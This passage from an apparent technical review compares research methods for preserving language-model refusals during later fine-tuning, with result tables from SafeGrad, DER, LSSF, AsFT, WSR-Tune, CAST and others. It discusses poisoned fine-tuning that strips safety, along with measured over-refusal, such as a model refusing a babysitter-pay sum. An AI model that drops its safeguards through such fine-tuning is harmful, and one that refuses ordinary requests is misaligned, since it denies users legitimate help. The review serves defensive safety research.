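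Overlap also doesn't depend on whether two changes point the same way. Suppose one weight change is (1, 0) and another is (0.6, 0.8). Each has a single direction, so their overlap is 0.6², or 0.36. Reversing the second change to (−0.6, −0.8) gives the same overlap, although the cosine goes from 0.6 to −0.6. The measure shows that different kinds of training use the same directions, which makes interference possible, but it can't show whether they interfere.

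The researchers applied the same measure to the models' internal states. They ran 5,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets through the models. The internal states produced by the two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with those produced by mathematics. A model could still distinguish harmful requests, and Ponkshe and colleagues accept that researchers can find a direction in a given model's internal states that switches refusal on or off. They doubt that such directions form a subspace that encodes only safety and remains stable during fine-tuning.

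### A low-rank safety component

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, claim to have found something close to that. They report a small set of safety directions that fine-tuning leaves largely unchanged and that is separate from general ability. Their safety vector comes from subtraction, as in RESTA, but they filter it before adding it:

1. Give the safe model 128 harmful requests with refusals, and record the outputs of each linear layer.
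2. Use singular value decomposition to find the main directions of those outputs, and keep enough of them to retain a set share of the information.
3. Project the safety vector onto these directions and add the result to the customer's model.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The refusal rates are for CatQA, a set of harmful questions from the RESTA study. The medical score measures how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference answer.

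| Customer's task | Measure | No repair | RESTA | LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | Task score | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| | Harmful requests refused | 12% | 72% | 100% |
| Question topics | Task score | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| | Harmful requests refused | 12% | 62% | 99% |
| Medical answers | Task score | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| | Harmful requests refused | 12% | 97% | 99% |

The fine-tuning data apparently included harmful examples, so the low refusal rates without repair don't measure the effect of benign fine-tuning. The two repairs still differed sharply. RESTA's full safety vector badly reduced performance on the customer's tasks, while LSSF's filtered version caused almost no loss and restored more refusals. The gap was smaller for a Qwen model, and RESTA caused no loss on news topics.

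Another experiment in the paper shows more directly that a model can become safer without losing ability. Training Llama 3.1 on a set of jailbreak prompts raised its refusal rate on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 87% to 98%. But its reasoning score fell from 68.3 to 20.0 and its instruction-following score from 81.7 to 35.0. When Zhou and colleagues instead added only the filtered part of that weight change to the original model, it also refused 98% of the requests, and it scored 68.5 and 81.9 on the two ability tests. The damage to ability was therefore a side effect of how the model learned to refuse.

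The two papers filtered different things, which may explain why these findings seem to contradict those of Ponkshe and colleagues. Ponkshe and colleagues tried to remove harm from the customer's weight change and found that this also removed usefulness. Zhou and colleagues left the customer's change alone and filtered the safety vector. A small addition can restore refusals even if the customer's training damaged them along directions that the model also uses for mathematics. The papers also defined their directions differently, one from weight changes and the other from a model's outputs when it refuses. Under a third definition, based on Fisher information, overlap with the sensitive directions didn't predict damage after LoRA training.

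LSSF's success does not establish that its directions belong only to safety, because projection also shortens the safety vector. The EnchTable results suggest that too long a vector can reduce both safety and task performance, and RESTA's poor scores on Llama 3.1 would be consistent with this. A fair test would compare LSSF with a shortened but unfiltered safety vector, and with one projected onto random directions, the control that undermined the candidates in the other paper. If LSSF still did better, the case for a separate safety component would be much stronger.

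### Merging models or mixing data

Developers can also merge models before release, by training a separate model for each objective and combining the weight changes. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared this with training one model on all the data. They trained the Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B chat models with DPO on ten preference datasets, divided into five groups by what the labels measured, such as helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness. They trained one model per group for merging, while for mixing they used data from all groups and tried three ways of choosing the proportions or removing conflicting examples.

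Their overall score averages the percentage gains in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness over the original chat model.

| Method | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Best data mixture | +10.16% | +1.53% |
| Simple weight average | +7.39% | +0.04% |
| Plain addition of task vectors | +2.83% | +0.60% |
| TIES | +0.49% | +0.99% |
| Best existing merge | +13.00% | +2.45% |
| The researchers' own merge | +14.97% | +3.36% |

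The best merges beat the best mixture on both Llama 3 and Mistral, but on each model, nine of the twelve existing merging methods did worse than the best mixture. The two strongest methods decompose each layer's weight changes and make the main directions of the different models perpendicular before adding them. Their large margin over plain addition suggests that the separate changes interfere and that much of the interference is avoidable.

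Yang and colleagues calculate harmlessness as the average of a safety score and a score for avoiding over-refusal, so the overall score is a weaker measure of safety than it appears. The table gives both component scores for Llama 3.

| Model | Safety | Answers harmless prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.16 | 26.97 | 59.07 |
| After helpfulness training | 89.83 | 42.06 | 65.95 |
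| Best data mixture | 92.10 | 50.11 | 71.11 |
| The researchers' own merge | 89.92 | 69.27 | 79.60 |

Training only on helpfulness raised the "harmlessness" score by 11.65% because the model refused fewer harmless prompts, even though it became slightly less safe. The same happened with Mistral, where helpfulness training lowered the safety score from 78.07 to 74.84 but still raised the average harmlessness score.

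More than three quarters of the winning merge's overall gain on Llama 3 came from this harmlessness average, which rose only because over-refusal fell. On safety alone, the merge scored worse than both the best mixture and the original model. (The paper reports an average of 73.21 for the mixture, which doesn't match its two component scores. Correcting it would lower the mixture's overall gain to about 9%.) A large drop in over-refusal may be worth losing about one point in safety, but a developer who mainly wanted a safer model would choose the mixture.

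On Mistral, the merge scored 84.25 for safety and 80.25 for answering harmless prompts, compared with 81.85 and 75.28 for the best mixture, and lost only half a point on honesty. The weight changes for safety and helpfulness could therefore be combined in one model without a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

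## Methods that preserve refusals during later fine-tuning

Merging combines weight changes after the training runs have finished. A company that fine-tunes models for customers can also intervene during training, by changing the gradients, the loss, the data or which weights are updated. Several such changes preserve most refusals. It is harder to tell whether they work by resolving a conflict between safety training and later fine-tuning, partly because many of the tests use poisoned data, which contradict the safety training by design. All the models in these tests had between 2 and 13 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to larger ones.

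### Gradient surgery

SafeGrad acts directly on opposing gradients. Yi and colleagues assume that the provider has a small set of harmful requests paired with safe responses, 100 by default. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the customer's gradient, g₁, on a batch of the customer's data.
2. Compute the safety gradient, g₂, on a batch from the safety set.
3. If g₁·g₂ is negative, project g₁ as PCGrad does, which removes its component along g₂. Otherwise leave g₁ alone.
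4. Move the weights a small distance against g₁ + ρg₂, where ρ is the weight on safety and equals 1 by default.

PCGrad would also project the safety gradient, whereas SafeGrad leaves it unchanged. If g₁ is (−0.6, 0.8) and the safety gradient g₂ is (1, 0), SafeGrad projects g₁ to (0, 0.8), and the update becomes (1, 0.8). Adding the original gradients would give (0.4, 0.8), which also lowers the safety loss, but less than half as fast.

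SafeGrad's safety loss is the KL divergence between the original chat model's predictions on the safety set and those of the model being fine-tuned. This loss penalizes changes to the probability of every possible next token, whereas an ordinary refusal loss rewards only the tokens of a recorded refusal.

The table shows harmful-response rates for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 after training on film-review sentiment, as the share of harmful examples in the customer's data increases.

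| Harmful share of customer data | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 34.9% | 51.0% | 53.0% | 54.1% | 53.8% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 3.1% | 16.7% | 24.2% | 32.7% | 37.5% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 3.9% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 4.2% |

SafeGrad lowered average accuracy on the film reviews slightly, from 94.3% without a defense to 93.7%. It worked about as well when the customer's task was classifying news topics or solving school arithmetic problems, and in two larger models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. But Yi and colleagues report no over-refusal test, and all their defense results come from models fine-tuned on poisoned data.

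When 5% of the customer's data was harmful, mixing in the safety examples worked as well as SafeGrad. SafeGrad worked better only when a larger share of the customer's examples called for answers that the safety examples ruled out.

An ablation at 20% harmful data helps to separate the effects of SafeGrad's two parts, projection and the KL loss. Mixing in safety examples left a harmful-response rate of 32.7%. Projection with an ordinary refusal loss lowered it to 11.7%, and replacing that loss with the KL loss lowered it to 4.4%. On these figures, projection accounted for about three quarters of the reduction. The KL loss matters more when safety data are scarce. With only 10 safety examples and 10% harmful data, projection left a rate of 31.5% with the refusal loss and 4.6% with the KL loss.

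This comparison probably overstates the benefit of projection. Mixing 100 safety examples into 1,000 customer examples makes safety about 9% of the training data, whereas SafeGrad adds a safety gradient at every step with the same weight as the customer gradient. Some of the drop from 32.7% to 11.7% may therefore come from the heavier weight on safety, and a run with the plain sum g₁ + g₂ would show how much. Yi and colleagues didn't test that or the KL loss without projection. The lack of a similar control weakened the early evidence for PCGrad, because researchers compared it with equal weighting even though PCGrad implicitly changes the weights.

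### How much projection can correct

When the cosine is negative, projection removes a component |cosine| times as long as the customer's gradient. When Yi and colleagues trained only on harmful answers, the cosine averaged −0.16. At that value, projection removes a component 16% as long as the gradient, but the remaining gradient is only 1.3% shorter than the original. On benign data, they measured a slightly positive cosine, so projection would remove nothing.

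An average cosine near zero can include many steps with a negative cosine, because each batch is noisy. Suppose the cosine alternates between 0.02 and −0.02 while the gradients keep the same lengths. Over two ordinary steps, the customer's training leaves the safety loss about where it was. Projection removes only the component that would have raised the safety loss, so the loss falls. A projection method can therefore protect refusals even when the two tasks' average gradients are perpendicular.

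A-GEM isolates the effect of projection because it applies the same projection without adding the safety gradient to the update. Alssum and colleagues tried it on a Llama 2 model. A-GEM cut the harmful-response rate after benign training on school arithmetic from 66.0% to 0.9%. When 10% of the training mixture was harmful, it cut the rate less, from 76.7% to 16.6%.

Projection alone worked best where the customer's data did not contradict the safety data. As in the earlier A-GEM results, the gradients must have opposed each other at some steps, but noise or drift could explain this just as well as a real conflict. The higher rate on poisoned data also suggests that much of SafeGrad's success there comes from the safety gradient it adds, although the two studies used different models and tests.

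### Replaying safety data

Alssum and colleagues compared six methods from continual learning, the study of how to train a network on one task after another. They first trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on arithmetic, film reviews or code. Methods that replay safety data could store 5% as many examples as the customer's data contained, or 250 for arithmetic.

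Their preferred method was dark experience replay (DER):

1. Before the customer's training begins, run the safe model on the stored harmful requests and their refusals. Save its logits, the raw scores that it gives to every possible token before they become probabilities.
2. At each training step, compute the ordinary loss on a batch of the customer's data.
3. Run the current model on a batch of the stored examples and compute the squared difference between its logits and the saved ones.
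4. Multiply that difference by a weight λ, add it to the customer's loss, and update the model on the total.

The table gives the results for arithmetic. The harmful-response rate is averaged over three sets of requests, and over-refusal over three sets of harmless ones. Learning without forgetting (LwF) penalizes changes in the model's last internal state on the customer's data, and stores no safety examples.

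| Method | Harmful responses, benign data | Accuracy, benign data | Harmful responses, 10% harmful data | Accuracy, 10% harmful data | Over-refusal, 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 76.7% | 22.4% | 1.3% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 2.3% | 20.8% | 14.4% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 16.6% | 20.6% | Not reported |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.7% | 20.4% | 3.0% |

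On benign data, DER kept nearly all refusals but lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, or 14 of the 500 test questions. It lost 1.0 point on film reviews and 1.8 points on code, or three of 164 problems. These losses are small compared with the large gain in safety, which suggests that later fine-tuning weakens refusals more through forgetting than through a conflict between safety and the new task. Another replay method, Refresh Learning, left even fewer harmful responses, but it lowered accuracy on film reviews from 95.4% to 87.3%.

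When 10% of the data was harmful, the poisoned arithmetic set contained 500 harmful examples, twice the number of stored refusals. No model can fit both sets where they require opposite answers to similar requests. As in the lock-picking example, the outcome depends on the weights on the two losses, and the model keeps refusing if λ is large enough. DER's low rate of 2.3% therefore shows that a provider can preserve refusals despite the conflicting data. Performance on the customer's legitimate task drops little, because arithmetic doesn't depend on the harmful answers.

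The SafeGrad study did not test its KL loss without projection, but DER, which uses no projection, comes close to that control. Much like the KL loss, DER matches the original model's outputs on safety data. Its harmful-response rate on arithmetic was only 4.8% even when 30% of the customer's data was harmful. Matching outputs may therefore be enough on its own, at least with 250 safety examples and a suitable weight.

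DER's drawback is over-refusal, which was 14.4% after arithmetic training, 8.9% after film reviews and 16.1% after code. Ordinary fine-tuning kept it at or below 1.3%, but only because that model complied with almost everything. Alssum and colleagues don't report how often the safe model refused harmless requests before the customer's training, so DER may have made the model more cautious or just preserved its existing caution. The stored examples contain only harmful requests, so they would not protect the model's ability to answer harmless requests that look similar.

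LwF's result on benign data is perhaps more informative than DER's, because LwF uses no harmful requests and no safety gradient. It only keeps the model's internal states on arithmetic problems close to what they were, yet this cut harmful responses from 66.0% to 2.7%. LwF also had the lowest accuracy in the table, so part of the protection may come from learning less arithmetic. Its results on poisoned data need caution because they are identical to the benign results on both arithmetic and film reviews, possibly through a copying error, and because its harmful-response rate rose to 55.6% with 20% harmful data.

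DER also worked in two other models, both trained on arithmetic. It cut harmful responses from 83.7% to 7.1% in Mistral 7B, where accuracy fell by 1.6 points, and from 78.8% to 4.0% in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, where accuracy rose by 2.2 points. DER needs little data. With 50 stored examples instead of 250, Llama 2's rate of harmful responses after training on poisoned arithmetic data rose only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

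### Which safety examples to add

If a few dozen examples can preserve refusals, the provider's choice of examples matters. Pham and colleagues sorted 2,483 safety examples into four types: refusing a harmful request, answering a harmful request safely, refusing a harmless request, and answering a harmless request. They added 50 examples of one type at a time to 20,000 ordinary instructions, and the examples of refusing harmful requests reduced harmful answers the most.

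Their behavior-aware sampling builds on this finding:

1. Use a classifier to label the behavior in each safety example, and keep only refusals of harmful requests.
2. Use a language model to assign each remaining example to one or more categories of harm.
3. Draw the same number of examples from each category.
4. Add them to the customer's data and fine-tune as usual.

The table compares this with randomly drawing the same number of examples from the whole pool. It shows the rates of harmful responses to SALAD-Bench requests strengthened with attacks. The researchers estimate a rate of 58% with no safety examples.

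| Safety examples added | 50 | 100 | 150 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.7% | 38.7% | 27.4% | 14.4% | 8.7% | 7.1% |
| Behavior-aware | 46.9% | 31.4% | 20.4% | 11.9% | 7.8% | 6.3% |

Careful selection helps most at 100 to 150 examples, where it lowers the rate by about 7 points. The number of examples matters much more than how they are chosen, since 250 random examples beat 150 chosen ones. Balancing the categories without filtering for refusals brought the rate at 150 examples down to 23.4%, so a good part of the gain comes from covering more kinds of harm. The paper's abstract reports a 41% reduction in harmfulness with 0.05% more data, but that reduction matches a run with 100 added examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000.

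As Pham and colleagues added more safety examples, over-refusal on XSTest rose while the gains in safety shrank. The filter may worsen over-refusal because it discards every example of answering a harmless request, and those examples would teach the model when not to refuse. Bianchi and colleagues, who built the pool, had already suspected that their training data held too few harmless requests that sound dangerous.

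These experiments provide less evidence about forgetting than the paper's title suggests. The main runs appear to use the Llama 2 base model, which had no safety training to forget, so they measure how quickly a model learns to refuse. The researchers also tested chat models, which did have safety training to preserve, but the advantage was small. With 100 examples, average harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 4 was 0.70 instead of 0.83 for Llama 3 and 0.97 instead of 1.09 for Qwen 2.5.

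### Limiting changes to the first tokens

Some methods need no safety data because they limit how the customer's training can change the model. In their 2024 paper on shallow safety alignment, Qi and colleagues proposed a loss that restrains the first five tokens of each answer. It compares the probability that the current model gives to the customer's target token with the probability that the original model gave it. If r is the ratio of the two, the loss multiplies the ordinary gradient for that token by

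w = 2 / (1 + rᵝ),

where β sets the strength of the restraint. At the start of training r is 1, so w is 1 and the method behaves like ordinary fine-tuning. Suppose the probability of a token has tripled. With β = 2, the setting for tokens two to five, w falls to 0.2 and learning at that position nearly stops. With β = 0.1, the setting for every token after the fifth, w is still 0.95. The first token gets an intermediate β of 0.5.

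The table shows results for the Llama 2 chat model, which gave harmful answers to 1.5% of requests before fine-tuning. The task scores measure word overlap with a reference answer for summaries and database queries, and accuracy for arithmetic.

| Customer's task | Harmful responses, ordinary | Harmful responses, constrained | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
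| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School arithmetic | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The constraint preserved most refusals and hardly affected performance on the first two tasks. In arithmetic, where the model scored 25.5 before fine-tuning, it lost about a quarter of the improvement. After training on 100 openly harmful examples, the constrained model answered 4.6% of harmful requests, compared with 88.9% for the unconstrained one. Qi and colleagues report no over-refusal results for the constraint. Benign fine-tuning did almost no damage to refusals in their other model, Gemma 7B, so the evidence that the constraint preserves refusals during benign fine-tuning comes from Llama 2.

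The loss is computed only from the customer's examples, without a safety gradient, so it slows learning at the start of responses whether or not an update opposes safety. Its success therefore supports the view that drift in the first few tokens causes much of the damage. The results may still overstate what the constraint adds on benign data, because gradually increasing the learning rate had already brought the rate for dialogue summaries down to 3.8%.

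### Penalizing movement in weight space

Other methods restrict changes to the weights directly. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a classic continual-learning method, adds a penalty of (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)² to the customer's loss, where θᵢ is the current value of a weight, θᵢ* is its value in the safe model and Fᵢ is its Fisher information for safety. The penalty makes the weights that most affect refusals the hardest to change.

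In tests by Alssum and colleagues, EWC protected safety unevenly and could reduce performance on the new task. After benign arithmetic training, the model still answered 44.8% of harmful requests. After training on code, it answered 8.7%, but its coding score was 8.5% instead of 20.7%. If safety depended on a fixed set of sensitive weights, EWC should have done better. Its failure on arithmetic is consistent with the evidence that Fisher information at the starting weights is a poor predictor of damage when the weights move further.

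*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the alignment direction d as a chat model's weights minus its base model's. It splits the customer's weight change into a part along d, which it doesn't penalize, and a part perpendicular to d, and adds λ times the squared length of the perpendicular part to the loss.

The researchers chose this design after finding that harmful fine-tuning moves a model's weights almost perpendicular to d. In Llama 2, the cosine between d and the weight changes from harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.0006. The cosine would be clearly negative if harmful fine-tuning simply reversed alignment's weight change. The near-zero average is therefore evidence that later training, even on harmful data, does not remove safety by undoing that change.

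The same measurement makes it doubtful that AsFT's direction matters. A weight change with a cosine of 0.0006 has less than a millionth of its squared length along d. If d is a single long vector, as the cosine measurement implies, almost the entire change is perpendicular to it, and AsFT's penalty is nearly the same as a penalty on any weight change. Yang, Zhang and colleagues report that penalizing only the part along d failed to protect the model, but the weights barely moved in that direction anyway. An ordinary penalty on distance from the original weights would be a better control.

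AsFT's own results look good, though most come from poisoned data. When Llama 2 learned to classify news topics, AsFT produced these rates:

| Harmful share of customer data | Harmful responses, ordinary | Harmful responses, AsFT | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4% | 1.6% | 82.9% | 83.0% |
| 10% | 17.6% | 4.0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 20% | 46.8% | 6.0% | 83.8% | 82.8% |

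The first row gives little information about benign fine-tuning because clean data caused hardly any damage to prevent. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) retested AsFT with benign data and full fine-tuning. When Llama 2 chat was fine-tuned on arithmetic, AsFT cut its harmful-response rate from 20.8% to 5.3%, but also cut its accuracy from 41.2% to 19.7%. The same model scored 25.5% before any fine-tuning in Qi and colleagues' tests, so AsFT seems to have stopped it from learning arithmetic, as a penalty on nearly all weight movement would. Accuracy also fell by almost half in Gemma 2 but rose by 4 points in Qwen 2.5, so the right penalty strength probably differs between models.

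### Freezing weights in new coordinates

Kim, Won and colleagues' method, WSR-Tune, freezes some weights completely. They argue that earlier attempts to do this failed because safety depends on combinations of weights rather than individual ones. Suppose a layer computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and harmful requests always produce inputs with x₁ = x₂. The layer's response to them then depends only on the sum w₁ + w₂. Freezing w₁ alone doesn't protect that response, because training can still change w₂. A developer who rewrites the layer in terms of the sum and difference of the two weights can freeze the sum and let training change the difference for the customer's task.

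WSR-Tune finds such coordinates in each layer it protects:

1. Run harmful requests with refusals through the model and record the inputs that reach the layer.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find the main directions of those inputs, and rewrite the layer's weights in coordinates that follow these directions.
3. For each new coefficient, add up the size of the safety loss's gradient over the safety examples.
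4. Freeze the 10% of coefficients with the largest totals and train the others on the customer's data.

The table gives results for benign mathematics training. The harmful-response rate averages plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak.

| Chat model | Harmful responses, ordinary | Harmful responses, WSR-Tune | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, WSR-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8% | 6.9% | 41.2% | 39.0% |
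| Llama 2 13B | 10.0% | 1.4% | 45.9% | 49.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3% | 5.6% | 12.1% | 13.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.6% | 2.7% | 67.3% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.4% | 5.0% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

WSR-Tune improved both safety and accuracy in four of the five models, which would be hard if the two goals competed strongly. However, safety improved only slightly in the newer models, where ordinary fine-tuning had done little damage. The main results also don't include a test for over-refusal, and any answer that didn't open with a standard refusal phrase was counted as harmful.

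The change of coordinates contributes less than the paper's argument implies. In the smaller Llama 2 chat model, freezing the most important weights in the original coordinates cut the rate from 20.8% to 9.2%. Using the new coordinates brought it down to 6.9% but lowered accuracy by a further 1.4 points. The new coordinates made more difference in a Llama 2 model that the researchers had trained for safety themselves, where freezing 10% of the weights cut the rate from 53.8% to 34.0% in the original coordinates and to 14.7% in the new ones.

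Freezing only 1% of the chat model's coefficients worked as well as freezing 10%, with a rate of 6.8%. Safety may depend on very few coefficients, but the learning rate could also explain the result, because the researchers chose a separate one for each method. Training at WSR-Tune's learning rate with nothing frozen would settle the question.

### Selecting data by gradient size

Bach and colleagues leave the loss and the weights alone and change only which of the customer's examples the model learns from. They had found that benign examples with large gradients do the most damage to safety, so their method filters each batch:

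1. Compute the loss of every example. Drop those more than one standard deviation from the batch average, which leaves about 68%.
2. Compute the length of each remaining example's gradient, and find the median.
3. Keep the examples whose gradient lengths are closest to the median, up to 20% of the batch.
4. Train on those examples only.

They trained three chat models with LoRA on four benign tasks in turn: general instructions, arithmetic, medical questions and reading comprehension. They measured the harmful-response rate on AdvBench after each task and averaged the four results. Each cell in the table gives that average first, then the average accuracy on the last three tasks.

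| Training data | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 36.7% / 59.1% | 44.2% / 46.5% | 16.6% / 54.2% |
| Random subset | 31.1% / 58.9% | 31.9% / 46.8% | 11.8% / 55.0% |
| Medium gradients | 10.2% / 60.9% | 18.3% / 46.4% | 6.0% / 58.1% |
| Smallest gradients | 8.4% / 60.1% | 13.3% / 44.5% | 3.0% / 56.3% |

Fine-tuning only on examples with medium gradients cut harmful responses by more than half in every model and did not noticeably reduce accuracy. Some of this improvement came from training on less data, since a random subset of the same size produced almost half of it in Llama. Harmful-response rates varied widely between tasks, with standard deviations of 5 to 17 points for the medium-gradient models. On HarmBench, a broader set of attacks, the method cut Llama's rate from 27.8% to 5.0%, while a random subset cut it to 17.2%.

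Fine-tuning on the examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety best but usually led to slightly worse task performance. Damage to safety therefore rose with gradient size across the whole range, as expected if the damage depends on how far each example moves the model.

Bach and colleagues argue against such a simple explanation because clipping large gradients helped only slightly, leaving Qwen 2.5 at 31.2%. But they trained with AdamW, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. Shrinking the gradients by a similar factor at most steps would hardly shorten the updates, so clipping is a weak test of the explanation. They also penalized divergence from the original model's outputs, which left the rate at 33.5%. This is surprising because LwF succeeded with a related penalty. The difference may be due to the strength of the penalty or to LwF's constraint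 on internal states.

The same filter also protected arithmetic, which is unrelated to refusing. When Qwen 3 trained on medical questions after arithmetic, its arithmetic accuracy fell by 32.5 points with ordinary training and by 2.5 points with the filter. Medicine and arithmetic don't call for opposite answers, so this loss looks like ordinary forgetting. The filter also reduced the loss of refusals, which suggests that the two losses share a cause. This evidence comes from only one model, though. In Qwen 2.5 and Llama, the filter preserved refusals but did not reduce average forgetting of earlier tasks.

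The method needs no safety data and no copy of the original model, but computing a gradient for each example adds about 51% to the compute needed for training. Bach and colleagues did not measure over-refusal.

### Requirements and evidence

The table sorts the methods by what a provider must supply. "Extra gradients" means gradients computed separately from the ordinary training update. The last column gives the explanation that each method's success favors, given the data it was tested on.

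| Method | Safety data | Original model | Extra gradients | Tests | Evidence of conflict or forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGrad | Yes | Outputs at every step | One per step | Poisoned data only, mainly a 4B model | Conflict, but only with the harmful examples |
| A-GEM | Yes | No | One per step | Benign and poisoned data, one 7B model | Either, since drift also opposes the gradients |
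| DER | Yes | Outputs saved once | None | Benign and poisoned data, 2B to 7B models | Forgetting on benign data |
| Behavior-aware sampling | Yes | No | None | Benign data, mainly a 7B model with little or no safety to lose | Neither |
| WSR-Tune | Yes, before training | No | Once, before training | Benign data, 3B to 13B models | Forgetting through shared weights |
| EWC | Yes, before training | Weights | Once, before training | Benign data, 4B to 8B models | Neither, since it often failed |
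| LwF | No | Internal states at every step | None | Benign and poisoned data, mainly a 7B model | Forgetting on benign data |
| First-token constraint | No | Outputs on customer data | None | Benign and harmful data, two 7B models | Forgetting, through drift in how answers begin |
| AsFT | No | Chat and base weights | None | Benign and poisoned data, 3B to 13B models | Forgetting, if the penalty mainly limits distance |
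| Gradient-size selection | No | No | One per example | Benign data, 4B to 8B models | Forgetting |

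## Methods for adding safety without losing ability

When a developer adds safety to a capable model, the safety training can overwrite skills that the model already has. Ouyang and colleagues saw this loss in GPT-3 and called it an alignment tax. Most methods for reducing it use the same tools that fine-tuning services use to protect a safe model's refusals, but they limit what the safety data can change instead of what the customer's data can change.

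Many of these methods give a better trade-off between safety and ability than ordinary safety training does. As with PCGrad, this doesn't show that handling conflict helped unless the method also beats well-tuned scalarization, which here means ordinary training on the best weighting of safety and ability data.

### Training only some attention heads

Each layer of a language model contains a set of attention heads, which pass information between positions in the text. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, argue that the alignment tax comes mainly from a small group of heads where safety and ability clash. Their method, conflict-aware sparse tuning (CAST), ranks the heads before safety training begins:

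1. For each head, compute the gradient of a safety loss on 500 harmful requests and the gradient of an ability loss on 500 MMLU questions. The opposition score is (1 − cosine)/2, which is 0 if the gradients agree, 0.5 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are opposite.
2. Switch the head off, and measure how much MMLU accuracy and the refusal rate change. Convert each change into a rank between 0 and 1. The importance score is e raised to the power of the ability rank minus the safety rank.
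3. Multiply the two scores and sort the heads by the result.
4. Train the lowest-scoring quarter of the heads on safety data and freeze the others.

A head can score high without opposing gradients. A head with perpendicular gradients scores 1.36 if it matters greatly to ability and little to safety, while a head with exactly opposite gradients scores 1 if it matters to neither. The researchers also seem to have left out the safety rank when they computed importance, because the published average for the bottom quarter of heads is 1.13, and subtracting one rank from the other would have put it below 1.

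The safety data consisted of 10,000 examples, half harmful requests and half harmless ones. The first number in each table cell is the average accuracy on two knowledge tests and two mathematics tests. The second is the average share of harmful requests the model resisted in three test sets.

| Heads trained | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
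| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| High-conflict quarter | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
| Low-conflict quarter | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |

Training all of Llama's heads lowered ability by 29.3 points. Training only a random quarter recovered 21.0 of those points, and training the low-conflict quarter instead recovered another 3.5. The random quarter also gave the safest model. Most of the benefit on Llama therefore came from training fewer heads rather than from choosing particular ones.

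An ablation on Llama supports this. Average ability was 56.0 when Cai and colleagues trained every head except the high-conflict quarter, and 57.8 when they trained every head except the low-conflict quarter. Training all the heads lowered it to 36.8, so adding the supposedly harmless low-conflict heads did at least as much damage as adding the high-conflict ones. All these runs used the same learning rate, and the researchers did not test whether training all the heads at a lower rate might have preserved much of the lost ability.

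On Qwen and Mistral too, training fewer heads helped more than choosing them by conflict. Training a random quarter of the heads recovered 20.6 of the 27.0 points that Qwen lost and 4.8 of the 9.4 that Mistral lost. Choosing low-conflict heads instead recovered a further 2.8 and 1.7 points. But the low-conflict models were 7 to 8 points less safe than the fully trained ones, so they may have kept more ability partly because they learned less about safety.

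The high-conflict quarter of heads did far more damage than a random quarter in both Qwen and Mistral, so the score is somewhat informative. In Qwen, though, the two middle quarters did as badly as the high-conflict one, with average ability of about 53 and 54. The score identified a low-conflict quarter that did less damage, but it did not predict the differences among the other three.

### What the head scores reveal about gradients

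Cai and colleagues also ranked the heads by gradient opposition alone. Training the least opposed quarter left average ability at 60.5 in Llama, 73.8 in Qwen and 33.1 in Mistral, about the same as with the full score. Training the most opposed quarter left it at 57.3, 52.8 and 25.6. This is the study's best evidence that gradient direction matters, because both quarters contain the same number of heads.

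Converted back into cosines, Llama's opposition scores average −0.26 in the most opposed quarter of heads and 0.34 in the least opposed quarter. The average cosine over all heads is slightly positive in each of the three models, between 0.01 and 0.05, so the result is not evidence that safety and ability oppose each other overall. Yi and colleagues found a similar cosine, 0.02, between safety and a benign customer task.

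The ranking also depends on the data used to measure ability. When the researchers used 100 school arithmetic problems instead of MMLU questions, the low-conflict quarter of heads was no longer the best to train. On Llama, training it left average ability at 54.7, compared with 62.1 for the quarter ranked just above it. The researchers suggest that switching off one head rarely breaks a chain of reasoning, so their test underestimates how much some heads matter for mathematics.

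Much of the measured loss of ability was in mathematics. Training all of Llama's heads cut its accuracy on school arithmetic from 87.4% to 20.8%, while MMLU fell from 59.4% to 46.3%. In one example, this model skipped its working and gave a wrong total for the frogs in two lakes. In another, it refused to calculate a babysitter's pay. Some of the drop may therefore have occurred because the model stopped writing out its steps or treated sums as dangerous requests, not because it could no longer do the arithmetic.

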